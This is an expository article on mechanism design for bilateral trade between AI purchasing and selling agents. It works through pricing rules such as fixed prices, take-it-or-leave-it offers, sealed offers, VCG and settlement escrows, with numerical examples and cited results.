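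In a single deal, a seller that valued its item at $0 gained $15 by claiming to value it at $80. Under the quota, a seller that makes this claim must also mark an $80 item as $0. It would sell that item for $30 on average, losing $50, whereas marking it honestly would have gained $5. The swap would leave the seller $40 worse off overall, so it marks its items as truthfully as the quota allows.

The quota forces some errors. The seller will rarely have exactly 50 items with a limit of $0, so on average it has to mismark about four of the hundred, and so does the buyer. As a result, about two worthwhile trades fail, and about two trades take place between an $80 seller and a $20 buyer, each of which destroys $60. The expected gains are $3,341 out of a possible $3,500, only slightly more than the $3,333 from running Myerson's second-best mechanism 100 times. The shortfall per deal is inversely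 proportional to the square root of the number of deals, so with 400 deals it is half as large.

*A note on linked bargaining* describes a better mechanism with a richer set of reports. Its shortfall shrinks exponentially, and it eliminates the unwanted trades in the limit. Jackson and Sonnenschein point out that when each party's limit can take only two values, it is simpler to fix a price of $50 and trade every item that at least one party wants to trade at that price. This completes every worthwhile trade in the example. A party loses on some items, but over 100 items it is almost certain to come out ahead. Unlike rationing, this method doesn't carry over to richer priors. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) confirmed the theorem behind rationing in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, after loosening one bound in the original definition of approximate truthfulness.

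Participation has to be all or nothing. A seller may withdraw from the whole bundle if its limits all turn out to be $80, but this becomes very unlikely as the bundle grows. If it could withdraw item by item, it would cheat. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's example, a seller has five items with a limit of $80 and five with a limit of $0. It marks the $80 items as $0 and the $0 items as $80. It then withdraws the $80 items, as if the quota had forced it to mismark them, and sells the others at an expected price of $45 instead of $30.

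Software can easily count reports, and an agent can safely report honestly without knowing the other side's prior. The condition that a principal's limits vary independently from deal to deal is harder to meet. If a cash shortage lowers all of a buyer's limits at once, the quota forces its agent to misreport half of them. Linking deals achieves nothing if the limits are perfectly correlated.

### Repeated trade with a credit line

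A long relationship can also help by making people willing to pay to continue it. Athey and Miller (2007), in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, studied two parties who meet repeatedly, with new, independent limits each time. They required honesty to be each party's best choice at every meeting, even if that party had learned the other's current limit.

In the earlier example, limits are evenly spread from $0 to $100. Under the broker's rule, the buyer pays the seller's limit and the seller receives the buyer's, at a cost of $16.67 per meeting. Charging each party $8.33 at every meeting would cover that cost and still leave each with an average gain of $8.33 per meeting. In a one-off deal, a seller with a limit near $100 would refuse to pay the fee, because it has almost no chance of a sale. In a lasting relationship, refusal means losing all future gains. These are worth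 $8.33 × δ/(1 − δ), where the discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar at the next meeting. They cover the fee if δ is at least one half. Athey and Miller prove that a discount factor of one half is enough in general.

The fees match the cost only on average. The payout under the rule can be anything from nothing to nearly $100 at any one meeting, and the accumulated balance eventually exceeds any limit, so somebody has to provide unlimited insurance. If payments must balance exactly at each meeting, the parties cannot reach full efficiency, however patient they are, and for many priors they can do no better than a fixed price, which captures 75% of the gains in this example.

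Athey and Miller therefore considered a credit line with a ceiling. While the balance is well within its bounds, the parties trade efficiently. When they have nearly exhausted their credit, they give up some trades to rebuild it, and when they have saved too much, they skip trading and make a withdrawal. Under this scheme, the parties get 90.1% of the possible gains at a discount factor of 0.67 and 98.9% at 0.95. For this prior, more finely tuned payments reach 100% when the discount factor is at least 0.93.

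AI agents can trade every second and hardly discount the next second, but this may not help them much because their principals' limits change more slowly. Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, allowed limits to persist from one meeting to the next and found that more frequent trading need not make efficiency possible even where greater patience would. A party whose limit will stay unfavorable for the next thousand meetings has little reason to pay to keep the relationship going.

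### Many buyers and sellers

Competition weakens the incentive to shade, because an agent that asks too much loses its deal to a rival. *A dominant strategy double auction* (McAfee, 1992) presents a rule for markets with competing buyers and sellers under which honesty is each agent's best strategy, whatever the others do. The rule prevents at most one worthwhile trade, the least valuable one.

Suppose four buyers have limits of $90, $75, $60 and $30, and four sellers have limits of $20, $35, $50 and $55.

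1. Rank the buyers from the highest limit down and the sellers from the lowest up, and pair them off. The first three pairs can trade at a gain: $70, $40 and $10. The fourth cannot.
2. Take the average of the fourth pair's limits, which is $42.50. If it lay between the third seller's $50 and the third buyer's $60, all three pairs would trade at that price.
3. Since it does not, drop the third pair. The first two buyers pay $60 each and the first two sellers receive $50 each.

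The $75 buyer can't lower its price by shading, because someone else's report sets the $60 price. The excluded $60 buyer could trade by reporting more than $75, but it would then pay $75. The market achieves $110 of a possible $120. If the fourth seller's limit had been $80, the average would have been $55 and the market would have achieved the full $120.

The dropped trade is the worthwhile one with the smallest gain, so with k worthwhile trades the loss is at most 1/k of the total gains. With only one buyer and one seller, dropping the trade would lose all the gains, so the method does not get around the theorem for two parties. The organizer in the example also keeps $20, the difference between what the buyers pay and what the sellers receive. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, note that this surplus can be almost all the gains from trade, and present an auction in which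 the sellers receive everything the buyers pay.

This can matter even in small markets. Cramton and colleagues cite a calculation by Gresik and Satterthwaite in which six traders on each side, with evenly spread limits, achieve 99.31% of the gains. When the item is standard, a purchasing agent can approach a dozen suppliers as easily as one, so finding rivals may be the simplest remedy. This doesn't help with a custom part that only one firm makes.

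### Correlated limits

When one party's limit gives information about the other's, a mechanism can use bets to make lying expensive. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed the idea for auctions in 1988. In the earlier example, the seller's limit is $0 or $80 and the buyer's is $20 or $100. If the two limits are both high or both low in 60% of meetings, and the parties trade at the midpoint of their stated limits, a $0 seller expects $26 from being honest and $36 from claiming $80, a gain of $10 from lying.

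The mechanism can attach a bet to the seller's report. A seller that reports $80 wins $20 if the buyer reports $100 and pays $30 if the buyer reports $20. A true $80 seller meets a $100 buyer 60% of the time, so it breaks even on the bet. A $0 seller meets one only 40% of the time and expects to lose $10 on the bet, which cancels the gain from lying. Slightly higher stakes make honesty strictly better than lying. With a mirror-image bet for the buyer, every worthwhile trade goes through, and whoever holds the stakes breaks even on average.

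However, when an honest $80 seller meets an honest $20 buyer, they make no deal and each has to pay $30. A party that could walk away at that point would do so, and the bets would stop working. The stakes also grow sharply as the correlation weakens. If the limits match in 51% of meetings instead of 60%, the seller must stand to win about $355 or lose about $370 over an item worth at most $100.

*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) proves a negative result for correlated priors, but only for a class of mechanisms in which the bets cannot work. For any fraction, however small, there is a correlated prior under which every mechanism in this class achieves less than that fraction of the item's value to the party that should have it, even if the mechanism may charge the buyer more than it pays the seller. These mechanisms must make honesty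 each party's best choice whatever the other party reports. The bets rely on a $0 seller and an $80 seller having different beliefs about the buyer, and those beliefs are irrelevant under this stricter requirement. The mechanisms also cannot use outside money to pay out a winning bet.

So correlation helps if Bayesian truthfulness is enough, the parties commit before they know the outcome, and they can cover large losses. Agents that estimate their limits from the same market data will often have correlated limits. But few principals would authorize an agent to pay $370 for failing to buy a $100 item, and the designer would have to know the correlation precisely to set the odds.

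### Proving a limit

In all these escapes, the agents' limits start out private. Another approach is to let an agent prove its limit, for example by showing its instructions in a form the other side can check. Just having this option can be enough to lead agents to reveal information, because the other side can then draw conclusions from an agent's silence.

Suppose everyone knows that the seller's limit is $0 and that the buyer's is equally likely to be $40, $60, $80 or $100. The price is half of what the seller expects the buyer's limit to be, so if nobody proves anything, it is $35. A $40 buyer can get a price of $20 by proving its limit, and a $60 buyer can get $30, so both do. A silent buyer must then have a limit of $80 or $100, which raises the price for silent buyers to $45. The $80 buyer now prefers to prove its limit and pay $40. Only the $100 buyer stays silent, so the seller can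 infer its limit too. Economists call this *unraveling*.

The result changes if the seller can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A buyer that proves a limit of $40 then pays $40 and gains nothing. Without any proof, the seller's best price is $60, and the $40 buyer gets no deal. When buyers can prove their limits, there is more than one equilibrium. In one, only the $40 buyer proves its limit, and the seller still asks everyone else for $60. Every worthwhile trade takes place, and the buyers gain $15 on average. In another, the seller takes silence to mean a limit of $100, so all the buyers have to prove their limits and they gain nothing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyzes such games in general. The informed party can do about as well as if it had committed in advance to what the other side would learn, but it can also end up worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

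Unraveling can also stop because proof takes money or effort to produce, because the other side is unsure whether an agent can provide it, or because the proof reveals too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors verify its strength, but refuses because they would also discover its weak point. A firm might similarly hesitate to show a purchasing mandate that also contains its plans for other suppliers.

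### Disclosure between programs

DiGiovanni and Clifton make disclosure conditional. Each party submits a program that can examine the other's program before revealing anything. The program discloses its party's limit only if the other program would do the same and then carry out the agreed deal. Otherwise it keeps the limit secret and falls back on a punishment, which in a sale could be a refusal to trade. They prove that such programs can support every efficient outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure against that punishment. A seller with a $40 limit and a buyer with a $60 limit would exchange limits and trade at $50. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns parties that can misreport their limits, and here any disclosed limit is assumed to be true.

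Two programs that simulate each other before acting could run forever. To prevent this, each program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other and responds to the result, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. A cheater can exploit the unconditional cooperation, but gains at most u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1), where u is the largest payoff in the game. With u = $100 and ε = 1%, that is about $2.

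DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current AI systems lack the transparency this requires. Independently trained neural networks may be unable to read each other's commitments, and a program that shows its code may reveal its limit before deciding to disclose it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) likewise says that sharing source code may be impractical and cause incompatibilities. Secure hardware that proves which code an agent runs could solve part of the problem.

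It would not solve the problem of the false mandate. The theorem about conditional disclosure assumes that whatever an agent discloses is true. But an AI agent knows its limit only from what its principal has written, and a buyer who would pay $70 is free to write $55. The agent can then honestly prove that its mandate is $55. The mandate is now the principal's report, and the principal has the same reason to shade it as in any other mechanism. If the two programs split the difference between proven mandates, the principals are again playing Chatterjee and Samuelson's game of simultaneous offers. The $40 seller and the $60 buyer still miss their deal in that game, even though their agents disclose their mandates truthfully.

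Disclosure gets around the theorem only when the evidence comes from someone other than the principal. For example, a buyer with a signed contract to resell the item for $70 can use it to prove something about its real limit that a mandate can't prove.

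## Choosing the rule that sets the price

If none of these exceptions applies, a designer has to relax at least one of the four requirements, and the common pricing rules differ mainly in which one they relax. They can be compared directly in the example where both limits are evenly spread from $0 to $100. The first best there is $16.67 per meeting, and the second best, the most that a voluntary rule can achieve without outside money, is $14.06. Two simple rules achieve $12.50. Closing the $1.56 gap to the second best requires a rule that works only if the designer and both agents have the right beliefs about where the limits lie.

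### Fixed prices

Under the simplest rule, somebody names a price in advance and the item changes hands if both agents accept it. At a price of $50, half of the sellers and half of the buyers accept, so a trade takes place in a quarter of all meetings. The accepting buyers have an average limit of $75 and the accepting sellers an average limit of $25, which makes the expected gains

¼ × ($75 − $25) = $12.50,

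or 75% of the first best. An agent needs no skill at haggling here and no opinion about the other side. It says yes if the price suits its principal, and nothing the other agent does can make that a mistake. The cost is that two parties whose limits lie on the same side of the price never trade. A seller with a limit of $55 and a buyer with a limit of $95 miss a possible gain of $40.

A designer who insists on this degree of safety has few alternatives to a fixed price. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that fixed prices, or lotteries over them, are essentially the only voluntary rules that give each party a dominant strategy when the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026), in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, give a short argument for rules without randomness. If the price varied with the seller's report while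 the buyer's report stayed fixed, the seller would choose the report that brought the highest price. The price the seller receives therefore cannot depend on the seller's report, and by the same reasoning the price the buyer pays cannot depend on the buyer's report. Since these are the same price, it depends on neither report.

*Optimal robust bilateral trade* (Čopič and Ponsatí, 2016) removed the technical conditions that Hagerty and Rogerson's proof needed. It also describes a rule that looks like a counterexample but is equivalent to a lottery over fixed prices. On the $0–$100 scale, the agents trade at the midpoint of their two reports, but only with a probability equal to the gap in dollars divided by 100. A $40 seller facing a $70 buyer expects 30% × $15 = $4.50 from an honest report and 20% × $20 = $4.00 from claiming $50, so the honest report is better even if the seller knows the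 buyer's limit. If a computer instead drew a price at random between $0 and $100, the price would have the same 30% chance of falling between the two limits and would average the same $55 when it did.

That lottery yields only $8.33 per meeting. In general, a lottery yields the average of what its prices would yield, so a designer who knows the prior does at least as well with the best single price. A somewhat wrong price does not lose much in this example, where $40 yields $12.00 and $30 yields $10.50.

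Fixed prices can do much worse under other priors. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) reviews what they can guarantee. The best fixed price achieves at least a share of the first best equal to the smaller of the two sides' acceptance probabilities, which is 50% here. But when worthwhile trades are rare, even the best fixed price can lose almost all of the first best, and Blumrosen and Dobzinski found a family of priors for which its share shrinks toward zero.

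### Burning money

Hagerty and Rogerson's result assumes that the seller receives everything the buyer pays. A rule can also *burn money*, meaning that the buyer pays more than the seller receives and neither gets the difference. The obvious way to do this, fixing a higher price for the buyer than for the seller, is wasteful. If the buyer pays $55 and the seller receives $45, only 20% of meetings end in a trade and the two together keep an average of $9.11 per meeting, compared with $12.50 at a common price of $50. Babaioff and colleagues note that burning money never helps the parties when their limits are independent and the rule is truthful only in the Bayesian sense, or when the rule is dominant-strategy truthful and uses no randomness.

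In November 2026 they proved that randomness can help a dominant-strategy rule. Suppose that most worthwhile meetings are between a $0 seller and a $48 buyer or between a $52 seller and a $100 buyer, though any other pair of limits is possible. No lottery over fixed prices can complete more than half of the trades in both kinds of meeting, because no single price suits both. A rule that always traded in both would run a deficit when a $0 seller met a $100 buyer. The buyer could report $48 and pay no more than that, and the seller could report $52 and receive no less than that. To keep both truthful, the rule would have to match those terms, leaving a deficit of at least $4.

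To cover the deficit, the rule can trade only 96% of the time in the two common kinds of meeting and always when the $0 seller meets the $100 buyer. It can then charge that buyer about $4 (4% of $100) for the extra 4% chance of a trade and pay the seller nothing for it.

In the two common kinds of meeting, however, the rule has to withhold the whole gain from both parties. When the $0 seller meets the $48 buyer, for instance, the buyer pays $48 and the seller gets nothing, because paying the seller anything would tempt sellers with slightly higher limits to claim $0. The parties benefit only when Babaioff and colleagues repeat the step along a ladder of many limits. For priors that put most of the possible gains two rungs apart, their rule leaves the parties at least about half of the first-best gain, while the share that fixed prices achieve can be arbitrarily small. *Robust Trading Mechanisms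 with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) had already presented a rule of this kind that beats every fixed price, but in a case with correlated limits.

Even so, Babaioff and colleagues show that no dominant-strategy rule that burns money can guarantee any constant share of the first best for all independent priors. The priors that favor burning money are also unusual, and the designer would have to know them in detail to build the ladder. For most designers, a fixed price remains the practical choice among dominant-strategy rules that need no subsidy. This doesn't apply to a go-between that keeps the difference between the buyer's payment and the seller's receipt as profit, because it wants that difference to be large.

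### One side makes the offer

A designer can avoid picking a price by letting one agent pick it. If the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, a seller with limit s asks (s + 100)/2, so a seller with a $40 limit asks $70. Averaged over all limits, the seller gains $8.33 and the buyer $4.17, for a total of $12.50. If the buyer makes the offer instead, it offers half its limit, and the buyer gains $8.33 on average and the seller $4.17. Choosing the proposer by coin toss gives each side an average of $6.25, so the total is still $12.50.

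The responder's dominant strategy is to accept any price that benefits its principal. The proposer shades its price in its own principal's favor, but it doesn't need to say anything false. If the agents could talk before the offer, bluffing would return, because a buyer could understate its limit in the hope of a lower price. The designer should therefore have the proposer commit to its price before the agents exchange any messages.

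Dobzinski and Shaulker prove that under every rule without randomness that gives one side a dominant strategy, the other side picks its favorite offer from a list of permitted prices. The designer chooses only what goes on the list, and a ceiling or a floor can help. According to *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018), replacing a fixed price with a price cap allows more efficient trade. In the running example, a fixed price of $70 yields expected gains of $10.50. If $70 is instead the most that the seller may ask, sellers with limits below $40 choose to ask less, and the expected gains return to $12.50. Any cap between $50 and $100 gives the same figure, so misjudging the cap within that range does no harm.

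Dobzinski and Shaulker study a floor on the buyer's offers. They prove that some floor always secures at least 74.6% of the greatest possible *social welfare*, while no fixed price can guarantee more than about 73.8%. Social welfare counts the item's value to whoever ends up with it, including a seller who keeps it, so these percentages are easier to reach than the same shares of the gains from trade. In the running example, forbidding all trade already secures 75% of the greatest possible social welfare.

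Choosing the proposer by a coin toss achieves at least half of the second best for every pair of independent priors. Hartline reproduces a short proof by Ilya Segal. No voluntary mechanism gives a party more than it gets from making its own best take-it-or-leave-it offer, so each proposer does at least as well as it would in the second-best mechanism. Since each side proposes half of the time, the two together get at least half of the second best.

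The share can fall close to one half. Suppose everyone knows that the buyer's limit is $100, and that the seller accepts an offer of x dollars with probability 1/(100 − x), up to an offer of $99, which it always accepts. Every offer up to $99 then earns the buyer $1 on average, so offering nothing is as good for it as any other offer in that range. When the seller proposes, it asks for $100 and always trades, for an average gain of $5.61. If the buyer offers nothing when it proposes, the coin toss yields the average of the two gains, $3.30, or 59% of what is possible. More extreme versions of the example bring the share arbitrarily close to half.

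Hartline gives a simple proof that the coin toss always achieves at least a quarter of the first best. In the running example, a buyer might have a limit of $70.

1. The possible gains with this buyer average $24.50. They equal the area under the curve that shows, for each price, what share of sellers have limits below it, from $0 up to $70.
2. The share is 70% at $70 and half of that at $35. Cut the area at $35.
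3. The part above $35 is at most $35 wide and 70% high. A buyer who offers $35 gains $35 with a probability of 35%, which is at least half of this part.
4. For the part below $35, let each seller ask the limit of a seller twice as high in the ranking of limits, which here means asking twice its own limit. This earns the seller at least half of that part.
5. The best offers do at least as well as these, and each side proposes half of the time, so the result is at least a quarter of the whole.

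The same steps work for any buyer and any independent priors. Better arguments have raised the figure. In July 2026 Jo put the worst case between 1/π (31.8%) and 46.02% of the first best, and others have since narrowed the range to the 36.8% to 43.7% given earlier. Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*, obtained the 36.8% guarantee, which is 1/e, by replacing the factor of two in the ranking with a random one. They also proved that 1/e is exactly the worst case for an existing extension of the rule to markets with many buyers and sellers and limits on which trades can happen together.

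Shang and Chen lower the ceiling by starting with a population of sellers in which some have the lowest possible limit, replacing those sellers with a miniature copy of the whole population, and repeating. The losses from greedy offers then add up across many price scales. Real priors are unlikely to look like this, and in the running example the coin toss gets 75%.

### Sealed offers with the difference split

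Both agents can also influence the price. Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* analyzes a game in which the buyer and seller make simultaneous offers and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. The game has an equilibrium in which both sides shade their offers, with the buyer bidding less than the item is worth to it and the seller asking more than the item is worth to it.

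1. Suppose the sellers' asks are evenly spread upward from some lowest ask L. A buyer that offers x trades with every seller that asks less than x, and the chance of this is proportional to x − L. Those sellers ask (x + L)/2 on average, so the average midpoint price is (3x + L)/4.
2. A buyer with limit b therefore chooses x to maximize (x − L) × (b − (3x + L)/4). Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 2b/3 + L/3.
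3. By the same reasoning, if the buyers' offers are evenly spread below some highest offer H, a seller with limit s asks 2s/3 + H/3.
4. The lowest ask comes from the $0 seller, so L = H/3. The highest offer comes from the $100 buyer, so H = $66.67 + L/3. The solution is L = $25 and H = $75.

A buyer thus offers 2b/3 + $8.33 and a seller asks 2s/3 + $25. The offer reaches the ask only if b is at least $25 above s. This is the second-best cutoff, so the expected gains are $14.06. Neither agent states its true value, and each has to work out how much the other will misstate its own.

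The agents could also settle into a worse equilibrium. Suppose buyers offer $50 if their limit is at least $50 and $0 otherwise, and sellers ask $50 if their limit is at most $50 and $100 otherwise. No agent can then gain by changing its offer, and the result is the same as with a fixed price of $50, which yields $12.50. The same strategies with $90 in place of $50 form another equilibrium, which yields $4.50. There is also an equilibrium with no trade, in which every seller asks $100 and every buyer offers $0.

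In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, human subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their offers broadly resembled the equilibrium with straight-line shading. These results don't show whether AI agents from different developers would settle on the same equilibrium.

The truthful version described earlier moves the shading into the rule, with a $25 cutoff and a price of (s + b + 50)/3. Consider a $40 seller that reports r. It sells with a probability of (75 − r)/100 at an average price of $37.50 + r/2, so it expects to gain

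(75 − r) × (r − 5)/200.

This expression is largest halfway between 5 and 75, at r = 40, which is the truth.

Honesty is best here only on average. If the seller discovered that the buyer's report was $70, it would report $45, the highest figure that still allows a trade, and sell at $55 instead of $53.33. The reports therefore have to stay secret until both agents have submitted them. The truthful version also still has the bad equilibrium in which no trade happens, since an agent gains nothing from honesty if it expects the other side to report a limit that rules out a trade. But it gives the agents an obvious equilibrium to settle on and spares them from calculating a strategy.

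### Payments that complete every trade

A designer can capture the remaining $2.60 per meeting only by giving up budget balance or voluntary participation. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, gives up budget balance. As with the imaginary broker earlier, the buyer pays the seller's limit and the seller receives the buyer's limit. Neither agent's report affects its own price, so honesty is a dominant strategy, but the sponsor pays an average of $16.67 per meeting.

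The bill could be much larger if the agents collude. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer reports $100, the buyer pays nothing, the seller receives $100, and the two principals can share the money. Making truthful reporting a dominant strategy doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that neither agent gains by lying alone.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet's *expected-externality* rule balances the budget by charging each party for the average effect of its report on the other.

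- A buyer that reports b takes the item from every seller with a limit below b. The average loss to sellers, counting zero when there is no trade, is b²/200, and the buyer pays that amount.
- A seller that reports s lets the buyer have something worth 50 − s²/200 on average, and receives that amount from the buyer.
- The seller returns a flat $25, so that the rule treats the two sides alike.

The buyer's total payment is then

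$25 + (b² − s²)/200,

whether or not a trade takes place. A $40 seller and a $70 buyer trade at $41.50. Honesty is best on average, every worthwhile trade goes through, and nobody has to put in outside money.

Many sellers and buyers would expect to lose by taking part. A seller with limit s expects to gain (100 − s)²/200 − $8.33, which is negative for every limit above $59.18. A seller with the highest limit almost never sells and expects to lose $8.33. Buyers with limits below $40.82 expect a loss for the same reason. Both parties would expect to gain in only 35% of meetings. Changing the flat payment helps one side only at the other's expense, because Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that the expected losses of the highest-limit seller and the lowest-limit buyer must add up to the full $16.67 under any truthful rule that completes every mutually beneficial trade without a subsidy.

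Both principals might sign a contract that binds their agents to the rule for a future purchase if neither knows its limit yet, because each then expects to gain $8.33 from the rule. A principal that already knows its limit is unfavorable would refuse.

### Who has to know the prior

All the figures so far assume that everyone knows the distribution of the limits. The rules differ in who needs to know it and in what goes wrong if they are wrong about it.

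With a fixed price, only the designer needs the prior, and an error in it prevents some trades but gives nobody a reason to lie. With a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the designer doesn't need to know anything. Hartline mentions the example of eBay, which lets each seller set a price or run an auction and does not adapt its own rules to the item. But the proposer's beliefs matter a great deal. If sellers think buyers' limits run up to $140 when they actually stop at $100, a seller with a $40 limit asks $90 instead of $70. Averaged over all sellers, the expected gains from trade fall from $12.50 to $6.30. The sellers' share falls from $8.33 to $5.40, which at least gives them a reason to correct the mistake.

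The truthful version of the sealed-offer game is more fragile, because the prior is built into the rule. Suppose the designer keeps the $25 cutoff and the price formula, but buyers' limits actually run up to $160 and the sellers know it. If buyers report honestly, a seller with a $40 limit does best by reporting $60. It then expects to gain $17.58, compared with $16.33 from reporting truthfully, so the rule no longer prevents the shading it was meant to remove. Dobzinski and Shaulker similarly object that Bayesian mechanisms in general may offer no meaningful guarantee if even one party is slightly wrong about a prior.

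A cautious designer might therefore look for a single rule that rewards honest reports of the limits whatever the prior, and achieves at least some share of the possible gains. Hartline shows that no such rule exists if it must also be voluntary and never run a deficit. Honesty would have to be best even for priors that put all the weight on one pair of limits, so it would have to be best whatever the other side reports. Now suppose that every worthwhile trade had at least some chance ρ of going through, and that for one pair of limits the chance was exactly ρ. The buyer in that pair could report a limit barely above the seller's and still get the item with a chance of at least ρ, at a price of about the seller's limit. An honest buyer must therefore gain at least ρ times the gap between the limits on average, and by the same argument so must the seller. Together they would have to gain twice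 what their trade creates on average, so the rule would run a deficit.

This result doesn't apply to the coin toss between proposers, because the proposer never reports its limit. The proposer uses its own knowledge of the prior to choose a price, and the designer still gets at least half of the second best without knowing the prior. A truthful copy of the coin toss is possible, but whoever runs it has to know the prior to calculate the offers. This is a serious argument against requiring literal truthfulness, since a rule that lets one agent shade its price openly can be more dependable than one that requires both to report truthfully but relies on a wrong prior.

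In theory, a designer who doesn't know the prior could ask both agents for it and compare their answers. Economists have built such rules for auctions and public goods. These rules depend on all the agents knowing the same prior exactly, and Hartline takes the rules' success as a sign that something is wrong with the model.

Past data are a more realistic source. Suppose a $40 seller has seen four earlier buyers with limits of $45, $60, $75 and $90. Asking $60 would have sold to three of the four and earned an average of $15 per buyer. Asking $75 would have earned $17.50, and asking $90 would have earned $12.50. The seller therefore asks $75, which is close to the ideal $70.

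Deng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade with Samples*, studied proposers that set prices in this way. A proposer may collect as many samples as it likes and stop at any point once it has seen at least one with which it could have traded. They prove that letting the better-placed side propose still achieves at least 1/25.2 of the first best, or about 4%, whatever the priors. If the proposer's price earns only half of the best profit on its samples, the guarantee also halves.

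A 4% guarantee is too low to help anyone choose a rule, but it shows that crude estimates can't destroy all the gains. A designer can also use samples to set a fixed price. Deng and colleagues cite a result that using one randomly chosen past seller's limit as the price secures at least half of the greatest possible social welfare. In the running example, this amounts to drawing a price at random between $0 and $100, so the gains from trade are $8.33.

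All these results assume samples of true limits. The records of a marketplace where agents haggle instead contain offers shaded to get a better price. A designer who treated those offers as limits would underestimate what buyers will pay and overestimate what sellers need. Records of who accepted a fixed price are more reliable, because an agent has no reason to refuse a price that suits its principal unless it expects its refusals to influence later prices.

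### One pair of limits under every rule

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $40 and a buyer will pay no more than $75, so together they could gain $35 from a trade. If the seller makes the offer, it asks $70 and the buyer accepts. If the buyer makes the offer, it names $37.50 and the seller refuses. A seller that knows how such buyers behave can infer from that offer that the buyer would have paid $75. Both agents then have a reason to reopen the bargain, and the rule works as described only if they can't reopen it. Under sealed offers, the buyer names $58.33 and the seller $51.67, so they trade at $55. The table gives the outcome for this pair and the expected gains over all pairs.

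| Rule | Result for $40 and $75 | Expected gains per meeting | For whom honesty is best | Who needs the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $50 | Trade at $50 | $12.50 | Both, always | Designer |
| Random price from $0 to $100 | Trade with 35% probability, at $57.50 on average | $8.33 | Both, always | Nobody |
| Buyer pays $55, seller receives $45 | Trade, with $10 burned | $9.11 | Both, always | Designer |
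| Seller makes the offer | Trade at $70 | $12.50 | Buyer | Seller |
| Buyer makes the offer | No trade | $12.50 | Seller | Buyer |
| Coin toss for the proposer | Trade with 50% probability, at $70 | $12.50 | Responder | Proposer |
| Sealed offers, difference split | Trade at $55 | $14.06 in the best equilibrium | Neither | Both agents |
| Truthful version of sealed offers | Trade at $55 | $14.06 | Both, on average | Designer |
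| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Buyer pays $40, seller receives $75 | $16.67, with a subsidy of $16.67 | Both, always | Nobody |
| Expected externality | Trade at $45.13 | $16.67, if both are bound to take part | Both, on average | Designer |

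## Handing both limits to a trusted mediator

Some pricing rules work only if each side's report stays hidden from the other. Under the truthful version of sealed offers, for instance, a seller that saw the buyer's report first would have reason to overstate its own limit. A mediator prevents this by taking both reports in confidence, applying the agreed rule, and telling the agents only whether they have a deal and at what price.

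A mediator can't raise the maximum achievable gains from trade (the second best), because the revelation principle already assumes that both agents report to a perfect mediator. In the running example, even an honest, unpaid mediator achieves at most $14.06 of the possible $16.67 per meeting. But a mediator may bring agents closer to $14.06 than haggling would, because an agent can make a reasonable offer without giving the other side something to exploit.

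The agreed price can still reveal the other side's offer. If the mediator splits the difference, a buyer that offered $60 and traded at $55 can work out that the seller asked for $50. This matters to parties that expect to bargain again. If there is no deal, they learn only that the buyer offered less than the seller asked.

### Settlement escrows

Gertner and Miller (1994), in *Settlement Escrows*, proposed a mediator of this kind for lawsuits.

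1. The plaintiff submits a demand and the defendant submits an offer to an escrow agent, who could simply be the court clerk. Either side may leave the escrow empty.
2. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, the case settles at the midpoint.
3. Otherwise the agent announces only that there is no settlement, and the parties go on negotiating and litigating as before.

In ordinary negotiations, a modest demand suggests a weak case, so plaintiffs are reluctant to make one. Gertner and Miller's model shows how this blocks early settlements. Suppose only the plaintiff knows the damages, which could be anything from $0 to $100,000, and the defendant is sure to lose at trial. Each side spends $5,000 if the case doesn't settle at once, and another $10,000 if it goes to trial. Just before the trial, the defendant can make a last offer.

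The model has no early settlements. If plaintiffs with damages of up to $20,000 openly demanded $25,000 at the start, the defendant would refuse. The demand would reveal that their damages were at most $20,000, so the defendant could spend $5,000, offer $10,000 at the end, and pay only $15,000 in all. The plaintiffs would not ask for less than $25,000, because a plaintiff who stays silent looks stronger and can expect a last offer of $30,000, which is worth $25,000 after costs. Instead, the defendant offers everyone $10,000 before the trial, and only a fifth of plaintiffs accept.

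With an escrow, a defendant that submits nothing doesn't find out whether the plaintiff made a demand, so it can't single out the weak cases for a low offer. In the best equilibrium for plaintiffs, the defendant and all plaintiffs with damages of up to $20,000 submit $25,000, and a fifth of cases settle immediately. If the escrow agent reports no settlement, the defendant infers that damages are above $20,000 and makes a last offer of $30,000, which settles another fifth. Average legal costs fall from $13,000 to $10,000 per side. The model also has an equilibrium in which neither side submits anything and the escrow has no effect.

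This doesn't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Gertner and Miller point out that the theorem concerns parties whose limits depend only on their own information, whereas a plaintiff's knowledge of the damages also affects what the defendant should be willing to pay. A used-car sale is similar if the seller knows about a fault. The escrow also leaves the parties free to keep bargaining, so it supplements haggling rather than replacing it.

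Babcock and Landeo tested the idea in a laboratory experiment based on this model, reported in *Settlement escrows* (2004). They compared bargaining with and without an escrow and varied the uncertainty. When one side knew more than the other, significantly more cases settled with an escrow.

Secrecy may also help AI agents because an agent can't be swayed by an opening offer it never sees. Gertner and Miller note that an opening offer can anchor the rest of a negotiation, and in the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, well-informed selling agents made concessions when buyers opened aggressively.

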